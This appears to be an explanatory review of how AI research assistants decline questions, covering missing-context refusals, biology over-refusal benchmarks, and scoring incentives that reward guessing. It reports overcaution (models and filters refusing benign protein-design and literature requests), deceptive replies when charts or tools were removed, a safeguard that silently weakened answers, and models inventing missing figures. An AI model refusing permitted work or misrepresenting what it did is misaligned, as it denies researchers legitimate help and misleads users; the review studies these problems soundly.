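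The models nearly always recognised when information was missing, but they also often blamed missing information in other cases. Given the benchmark's mix of cases, these rates imply that only about 28% of the replies blaming missing information came from cases where the researchers had removed something. That count is a little strict, because more information would also resolve some of the other cases. For example, a full list of salaries would settle the question about average income. Counting cases like this as correct raises the share to about 53%. A researcher should treat "I don't have enough information" as a default phrase until the assistant names the missing item.

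The benchmark is another reason not to read too much into GPT-4o's refusals. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. If one question in ten were unanswerable, at most about 15% of its refusals would be for questions with missing context. The answerable questions contained deliberate distractions, so GPT-4o probably refuses ordinary questions less often.

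A second version of the test, which gives several documents per question, is closer to a scientific assistant's work. Claude Sonnet 4 declined for the right reason in 73.0% of the unanswerable single-passage cases but 36.1% of the multi-document ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the best multi-document result, at 47.4%. When the documents lacked a critical piece of information, the models still answered 57% of the time on average, so a researcher who investigates only refusals will miss many cases of missing context.

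### Checking the context separately

A developer can also check the context without relying on the model's refusal. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a second model to judge whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question. They count context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille does.

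Their definition makes the counterfactual test more exact. Context is missing when the text is insufficient and some existing item would make it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be true, so the checker can apply it without knowing the right answer. Adding a badly run study of old mice would make the context sufficient for the compound K question, even though the evidence would still be weak.

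The best checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts. Such a checker could make a refusal much more informative. Of the 469 QASPER refusals, 99 involved insufficient context and 370 didn't. If the checker were right 93% of the time in both groups, it would flag about 92 of the 99 and 26 of the 370 as having insufficient context. About 78% of the flagged refusals would be correctly flagged, whereas only 21% of all refusals involved insufficient context. This assumes that the checker is as accurate on scientific papers as on general-knowledge questions, and that it doesn't make errors on the same passages as the model that answers.

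Joren and colleagues also found that models declined less once they had retrieved text:

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

A developer would want some of that fall, because the text often contained the answer. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where it didn't. Wen and colleagues found that irrelevant passages make models decline more often. The results probably differ because their passages came from unrelated questions, while a search returns text on the right topic. Three abstracts about compound K in young mice look much more like an answer than an unrelated passage does, so a real search tool probably makes a model too willing to answer.

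Using the checker to block every answer that lacks sufficient context would also block many correct ones. The larger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from training, and others came from filling in a missing step or guessing right on a yes/no question. A correct guess with no source is of little use to a researcher, though an answer from training may be worth following up. Joren and colleagues instead combined the checker's verdict with the model's own confidence to decide when the model should answer. When the model answered the same share of questions, up to 10 percentage points more of its answers were correct than with confidence alone, but on one set of questions the verdict made no difference.

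### Missing figures and broken tools

Researchers often ask about a figure that the assistant can't see because the upload failed or the software extracted only the text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a direct test of this. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted the replies that misrepresented what the model had done, for instance by answering as if the chart were there. In another test, OpenAI disabled or broke the model's browsing tools.

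| Test | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chart removed, deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tools broken, deceptive replies | 61% | 11% |

OpenAI got this improvement by removing important content from requests, disabling tools or making them return errors, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The tests resemble that training, so they may overstate how well the model handles other gaps. On AbstentionBench, which covers many more kinds of unanswerable question, the share the model correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

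A missing chart is also easier to notice than an incomplete one. If a PDF reader drops the line for old mice from a graph but keeps the rest, the model may describe the graph without noticing the gap. And because OpenAI removed every image, the test can't measure how often the model reports a figure as missing when it is there. Without that rate, a researcher can't tell how much to trust the response "I can't see the chart".

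### When asking beats declining

Where the researcher has the missing item, the assistant could simply ask for it. Models seldom do. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. These are the results without any retrieved text:

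| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Clarifying question asked, when the question was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. The models did rarely ask for clarification, but they recognised ambiguity less reliably than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4.1 also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly distinguished between the two kinds. Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. If these models had asked whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would often have bothered people with unnecessary questions.

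In the first test, the models were also told to answer the question directly, which must have discouraged them from asking clarifying questions. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, retrieved text, which a scientific assistant nearly always has, made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking them on ambiguous questions dropped from 2.3% to 0.3%.

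Newer models don't necessarily ask for more context. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 seeks much less context than GPT-5.2 in a test of realistic health conversations. The newer model was more precise when it already had enough information, but worse at asking when something might be missing. Asking fewer questions saves time for users who gave all the details but hurts those who left something out.

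*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) proposes that an assistant should ask the user for missing information they could supply, and decline if nobody could supply it. For example, an employee might ask about redundancy pay, which requires two years of service. If the assistant has the right law but doesn't know how long the employee has worked there, it should ask. Baidya trained a small model to choose between answering, asking and declining. It scored 55.6% on a measure that averages performance over the three choices, while the best version without such training scored 35.3%. The rule works well for underspecified questions but less well when retrieval fails, because the assistant declines when a topic is absent from its own documents. A scientific assistant should search further before it declines or asks the researcher for a paper it could find itself.

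The earlier cost model shows when asking is worthwhile. Let r be the chance that the researcher can supply the item, v the expected value of the answer the assistant could then give, and a the cost of the extra exchange. Asking beats declining when

r × v > a

Suppose the missing item would make the assistant 95% sure of its answer. With a penalty of c = 4 for a mistake, the expected value of answering is then v = 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should ask whenever r, the chance that the researcher can supply the item, is above about 0.13. A researcher who pasted half of a results table can almost certainly supply the other half, so with r = 0.9, asking is worth about 0.58. For the question about old mice, r might be only 0.05, and asking is then worth slightly less than declining.

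When an unclear question has only a few possible meanings, the assistant can answer each one instead of asking which was meant. If someone asks whether compound K works, the assistant can reply that the compound improved memory in young mice and that the search found nothing on lifespan. This takes the researcher less time than explaining what they meant by "works".

### Finding out what a refusal means

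Assistants rarely ask for the context they lack, so the researcher often has to work out what went wrong. The following steps start with the quickest.

1. **Read the reason.** If the assistant cites a rule, more evidence won't help, though a fact about the purpose of the work might. If it names a specific gap, such as the age of the mice, the researcher can check that against the papers. If it only says that it lacks information, the researcher should ask which item would settle the question. The reply may be wrong, but it gives the next step something to test.

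2. **Supply the item.** This could be the control group's scores, a readable copy of a figure or a paper the search missed. If neither the researcher nor the assistant can name an existing item that would settle the question, the answer may be unknown, and the researcher can go straight to a wider search.

3. **Ask again in a new conversation, with the same wording.** If the assistant now answers and the supplied item supports what it says, the first refusal was probably due to missing context. If it answers without using the item, the change may be chance or a reaction to having more text. The researcher can repeat the question with an unrelated paper in place of the item. If that also produces an answer, the item made no difference. If the assistant still declines with the right item in front of it, either it can't read the item or it is over-refusing.

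4. **Try a control question with a known answer.** The researcher picks a fact that is visible in the supplied file, such as the number of treated mice in a figure. A yes/no question is a poor choice because a model can guess it. A correct answer shows that the assistant can read at least that part of the file. If the assistant declines, the researcher can paste the fact into the question as plain text. If it then answers, the file was the problem, and if it still declines, it is over-refusing. Someone who uses the assistant every day could try 20 such questions. If it declined two of them, f would be about 10%, and with the other QASPER figures unchanged, 52% of refusals would mark a real gap at the 10% rate. Twenty questions give only a rough estimate, but it describes the assistant the researcher actually uses.

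5. **Widen the search.** For compound K, this means trying its chemical name and any code names, opening the full text of the three papers, following their references and using a second database. If a study of old mice turns up, the search had failed, and the researcher should add the paper and ask again. If nothing turns up, it becomes more likely that nobody has done the study, but unpublished or badly indexed work could still exist.

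## Policy refusals that stop legitimate research

Supplying a missing paper won't change a policy refusal. The evidence may already be ample, but the system usually lacks information about who is asking and why. A lab working on an antidote and someone planning to misuse the work could use exactly the same words to ask for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin.

Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, tested Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench. His team studies glioma, a type of brain cancer, and he told Mackenzie that Claude refused some of their prompts on herpesviruses and brain tumours. Mackenzie describes the refusals as consistent with Claude's biosecurity rules. Francis understood the caution but found the safeguards too stifling. "We're not doing anything that's biosecurity-related in the slightest," he said. Mackenzie doesn't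 give the wording of the prompts, so readers can't judge how close they came to a real hazard. The workbench is built for scientists but runs on Anthropic's existing models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026).

### How a policy refusal can pass for missing evidence

Francis knew his field well enough not to mistake the refusal for a gap in the literature. If a new student asked whether herpesviruses play a part in brain tumours and got only "I can't help with that", they might conclude that nobody had studied the question. Other replies are just as ambiguous.

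| What the scientist sees | Possible policy cause | Possible evidence cause | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | A filter blocked the question | The search found nothing | Concluding that the literature is silent |
| An answer with a step left out | The model held the step back | The papers don't report it | Assuming that nobody has published it |
| An unusually thin answer | A less capable model wrote it | The studies are weak | Rating the evidence too low |

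The third case can arise with Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in 2026. When its filter flags a biology question, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes an earlier safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. That safeguard concerned AI research, but if a similar one applied to biology, a biologist could not tell whether a weak answer reflected a hidden limit or thin evidence.

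Clear labels could prevent all three mistakes. Without them, a researcher may spend hours checking for missing context when a rule caused the refusal.

### The same task with three levels of risk

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse biological research prompts. Their benchmark, RefusalBench (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Muhamed and colleagues), has 141 prompts on protein design and related tasks, arranged in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set differ only in the target protein.

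| Risk tier | Target protein | Example from one set | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | A human protein with no biosecurity flag | EGFR, a human protein | 20.0% |
| Borderline | From a priority pathogen, or one that needs a high-containment lab (level 3) | A protein from the tuberculosis bacterium | 33.6% |
| Dual-use | A toxin, or a protein from an organism on the US select agent list or needing the highest containment (level 4) | A toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus* | 41.8% |

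In May 2026, the researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times, instructing them to act as a helpful computational biology research assistant. Other language models judged the replies. Below, a strict refusal is a reply that declines outright or deflects to a different or narrower task. The averages above leave out Nemotron, a model the researchers added later.

The researchers also wrote 15 prompts as a positive control, to check that a model refuses when it clearly should. These prompts ask for practical help towards an explicitly harmful goal and have no medical or defensive purpose. The researchers have withheld the text.

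| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | Should-refuse prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% | 100% | 0.677 |
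| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% | 0.787 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 10.7% | 0.379 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 72.0% | 0.081 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% | 0.132 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 48.0% | 0.064 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 73.3% | 0.085 |
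| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 89.3% | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 45.3% | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.013 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 9.3% | 0.013 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.004 |

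Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Among the models with low rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the research prompts but refused 96% of the clearly harmful ones, whereas Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused a harmful prompt only once in 75 attempts.

The refusal rate also depended on the task. For benign human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

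### Why the refusal rate misranks models

Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine, combines sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of requests a model should refuse that it does refuse, and specificity is the share of legitimate requests that it doesn't refuse.

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Weidener and colleagues treat dual-use prompts as ones a model should refuse and benign prompts as legitimate. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its sensitivity is 0.817 and its specificity is 0.970. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.787 for Grok. A model that refuses every prompt, or none, scores 0. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts and 91.5% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.953 + 0.085 − 1 = 0.038.

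Kimi has the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but it barely distinguishes a human protein from a toxin. Grok ranks seventh on refusal rate and first on J, the refusal rate for dual-use prompts minus the rate for benign ones. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6% while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%, so J fell from 0.667 to 0.234.

J has its own weakness here because the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context. The *Staphylococcus* example asks for a protein that binds to the toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. A model that helps with it loses points, though many biologists would call the help correct. Weidener and colleagues therefore also calculate J with the 15 clearly harmful prompts as the ones to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rises from 0.132 to 0.922 and Nemotron from 0.064 to 0.889, while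 the Claude models' scores stay the same. The researchers prefer the first version because it is harder to tell apart prompts that differ only in their target. For a scientist choosing an assistant, the second is probably more useful, since it doesn't reward a model for refusing work on treatments.

### Partial answers and uniform reasons

Nine of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues class as frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts, and in at least a tenth of their replies they addressed the task with caveats but left out something substantial. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 64.3% of its dual-use replies. A count of refusals misses these replies, which could range from a nearly complete procedure with a disclaimer to harmless general background. The researchers haven't yet examined the content of these replies, so nobody knows how much risk the replies pose.

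Safety may not explain most of the omissions. Of the 540 partial replies from these nine models, only 32.4% gave a safety-related reason. Partial and deflecting replies were also more common on benign prompts (18.0%) than on dual-use ones (13.5%), although that is partly because outright refusals leave fewer replies that could be partial. An incomplete protocol therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a rule removed the rest.

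The Claude models' refusals were far more uniform. Of their 2,223 strict refusals, 2,218 (99.8%) were coded "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues infer that the refusals came from a few standard texts, with little case-by-case reasoning. But their coding rule probably explains much of the uniformity. When a provider's content filter blocked a reply, they entered "safety policy" automatically, without consulting the judges. In a smaller follow-up test, filters produced the overwhelming majority of the Claude refusals. The 99.8% figure therefore can't show how the models reason about risk, though it is consistent with a filter making most of the decisions.

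Wintermute and colleagues (2026) found similar results with BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark of 61 routine analyses based on published papers and 46 fictional scenarios that conceal a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and many combinations refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. The refusals most often came from a provider's filter that stopped the work before the model began to reason. No studies had been evaluated at that point, so these refusals give no information about the literature.

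### How far the RefusalBench results apply

All five RefusalBench researchers work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they report that some providers had refused the team's own routine prompts. They publish their code and most of their data. They tested single requests about designing and analysing proteins, so the refusal rates may not apply to literature questions like Francis's. No expert panel judged whether each borderline or dual-use refusal was warranted.

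The paper also defines strict refusal inconsistently, sometimes including replies that were off-topic or cut short. This affects its claim that DeepSeek R1 has a distinct pattern of refusing benign programming tasks. R1 strictly refused only 0.4% of benign prompts, so the pattern must come mostly from replies that failed for some other reason.

Several of the tested models are no longer current. Anthropic's October model report (2026) covers Claude Sonnet 5.5 and mentions Opus 5.5. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, whereas the benchmark tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results date from May 2026 and shouldn't guide anyone's choice of a model now.

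### The dispute over broad filters

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for blocking almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, including many that were very likely harmless. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and useful and harmful biology often look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions can also present their work as ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

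Anthropic narrowed the filter in August and reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. Patients, students and clinicians gain the most. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and the company acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Researchers object that this caution hinders their work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which introduces BioSecBench-Refusal, argues that refuse-first models disrupt legitimate work and reduce trust. It quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who describes his daily experience with the best models as "one of frustration". Some reviewers also want stronger evidence of the danger. *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1,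 and recommends one. Not all scientists want looser rules, though. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI.

Much of the disagreement is about how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to block a researcher. J weights the two error rates equally. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 requests are dangerous and that models respond to them as they do to the dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 would answer about 1.8 of the ten and refuse about 300 legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would answer none of the ten but refuse about 3,230 legitimate requests. Sonnet is the better choice only if answering one dangerous request does more harm than refusing about 1,600 legitimate ones.

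A broad filter is easiest to defend when it blocks detailed laboratory help with dangerous pathogens, which could help start a pandemic, and hardest when it blocks questions about published findings that a textbook already answers. Both models refused all 15 clearly harmful prompts, so Sonnet's extra refusals added no protection on those prompts.

### Verified access for life scientists

Developers are trying to ease the conflict by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, as of 1 September 2026 the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and only a set of US organisations had access to its most capable model. Life scientists can now apply for advanced capabilities, including those of the newer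 Mythos 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may matter to a lab with unpublished results.

OpenAI has one access programme for its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a specialist model for the life sciences. For the general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation may use the access only for purposes OpenAI approves and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access without a refund. GPT-Rosalind has been available worldwide to eligible organisations since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but a subscription alone doesn't include it. Selected developers and government partners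 working on pandemic preparedness can use it for free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

These programmes will probably help an established laboratory much more than a scientist without an institution. They also require an application, which someone with a single question about herpesviruses is unlikely to fill in.

### Context that nobody can check

A blocked researcher could explain who they are and what the work is for. This resembles supplying missing context, because the information exists and might change the response. But anyone can type "I study brain tumours at a university", whether or not it is true.

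Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from someone who means harm. If honest and dishonest users are equally likely to give a respectable purpose, giving one doesn't change that risk. If half of honest users can pass an institutional check but only one in 200 dishonest users can, the risk among users who pass is about one in a million.

Let q be the chance that the user means harm, B the benefit of answering an honest user and H the harm of answering a dishonest one. Answering is worthwhile when

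(1 − q) × B > q × H

If q is one in 10,000, the assistant should answer unless the harm would be at least about 10,000 times the benefit. A summary of published studies on herpesviruses and tumours should easily meet this test. Detailed help with a dangerous pathogen might not, and the decision would then depend on verification.

Weidener and colleagues tested whether five models would refuse less when told, without proof, that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. The statement didn't noticeably reduce refusals in any of them, though three almost never refused without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the benign prompts with the statement (61.7%) than without it (41.7%), but this comparison used only 12 prompts, so the increase may be due to chance.

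Ignoring a user's stated purpose makes sense when a lie could do great harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some users had obscured the purpose of their work, and that Anthropic still doesn't know what they intended. But an assistant can safely use an unverified purpose to narrow its answer. If a researcher says they only need to know whether anyone has found herpesvirus DNA in gliomas, the assistant can report the published findings and leave out laboratory procedures. It doesn't have to believe the researcher, because the narrower answer would be acceptable whoever had asked.

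## Why models answer when they should decline, and how they are trained not to

Overcautious filters block questions that an assistant could answer. Models also make the opposite mistake and answer when they have almost no basis for an answer. With no search tool, GPT-5.4 answered every LitQA2 biology question and got more than four in five wrong. The way developers score their models is probably part of the cause. Researchers have tried to correct this mistake by changing the scoring, the instructions and the training.

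### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student sitting an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is more than a blank earns whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both know the answers to the same 60. One declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at random on those 40, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70 because wrong answers lose no points. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will release the one that guesses.

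Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, and may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains an invented fact. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores higher than "I don't know" when the search fails.

Models also have to guess at many facts. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model will make errors at this stage even if every sentence in the collection is true, because some facts follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a capital city wrong,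 because capitals appear many times. Models are probably more error-prone on measurements that only one paper reports, since these are also rare in the text.

The proof that guessing raises a model's score is simple and hard to dispute. It is less certain that this explains how models behave, because that depends on whether developers train and choose models by these scores. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know whether developers do this, but evidence from training itself would make the case stronger.

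### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points and a blank still scores zero, the earlier threshold for a plain answer applies, with L as the cost of a mistake. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a chosen level t, the examiner sets t = L/(1 + L) and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which must be an error, since 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. In the two-model example, the model that guessed drops from 70 points to 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that declined stays at 60.

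Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also want the question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their paper published in Nature, calls this an "open rubric". Without it, a model can't tell how cautious the examiner wants it to be.

The Nature paper tests the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers added a simple check to four models. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it declined. The published scores are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring:

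| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check prevented 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers but also removed seven right ones. Most people would accept that trade, but it lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 49% to 42%, and the other three models' accuracy fell too. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

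Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With one point off for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty. But the models were still too confident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

Some developers already report more than accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a model does best by answering only when it is more than 50% confident. They also compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors.

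The same thing happens with scientific assistants. Out of every 100 LitQA2 questions, PaperQA got about 37 right and 11 wrong and declined the rest, while GPT-5.4 with web search got about 70 right and 22 wrong. GPT-5.4's accuracy is nearly twice PaperQA's, but with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the two score nearly the same, at only a few points each. The comparison is rough because the question formats differed, but it shows why a benchmark should report wrong answers separately from declined questions.

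### What reasoning training did to declining

AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, provides some of the missing evidence about training. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets, which include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers made unanswerable science questions by taking problems from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and deleting everything before the final question. For instance, a problem that described a reaction and then asked for its yield would become "What is the yield?" They did the same with two sets of mathematics problems.

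The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, including in mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer made its answers to solvable problems more accurate but did not make it decline more often, and sometimes it declined less. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and models sometimes made up figures missing from the question and carried on.

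The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released a copy after each stage of training, so it is possible to see when the models got better or worse at declining. They improved in most situations while learning from example replies and then from people's preferences between replies. They got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This fits the account of Kalai and colleagues well, since such a reward gives nothing for a good refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues offer the link between this reward and the worse results as a hypothesis, because other things also changed between stages.

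The figures depend on how accurately a small language model sorted the replies. It was 88% accurate on replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, but neither is a reasoning model, so its accuracy on the replies behind the 24% figure is unknown. The drop appeared on every dataset, so sorting errors probably don't account for all of it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined models' unspoken doubts more closely. They gave five open reasoning models 1,000 mathematics problems that lacked key information or were otherwise flawed, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. When the models failed to do so, they either invented the missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. When the researchers interrupted the models that ran on and asked for an immediate answer, the models replied "I don't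 know" at some point in more than half of the cases.

This is weaker evidence of awareness than it sounds, because each interruption gives a model another chance to label the problem unanswerable. The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, but that request reveals the answer. Their best evidence comes from the models' hidden states, the numbers computed inside a model as it works. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier that read these numbers could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones more than 80% of the time for most of the models, so the hidden states reflected the problem's flaw even when the reply didn't.

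### Newer models on Arctic science

These models are now old. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers. The researchers didn't give the models the papers. Each question came with the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, the researchers replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice.

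The table shows how many of every 100 questions each model declined, answered correctly and answered wrongly. Wilcox and colleagues report how often each model declined, and the numbers of right and wrong answers are estimates based on their other scores. The penalty column subtracts three points for each error, and the last column shows how many more questions the model declined in the second version.

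| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 3 | Extra declined with right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 34.1 | 2.9 | 25.4 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 30.6 | 20.9 | −32.1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 40.1 | 18.6 | −15.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 44.7 | 19.2 | −12.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 55.5 | 38.1 | −58.8 | 3.9 |
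| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 56.6 | 37.4 | −55.6 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 57.5 | 42.3 | −69.4 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 51.7 | 48.3 | −93.2 | 1.5 |

Sol ranks first of the eight models and Astra second to last when only right answers count. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Astra ranks first and is the only model to score above zero. Astra was right about 92% of the time when it answered, compared with about 58% for Sol.

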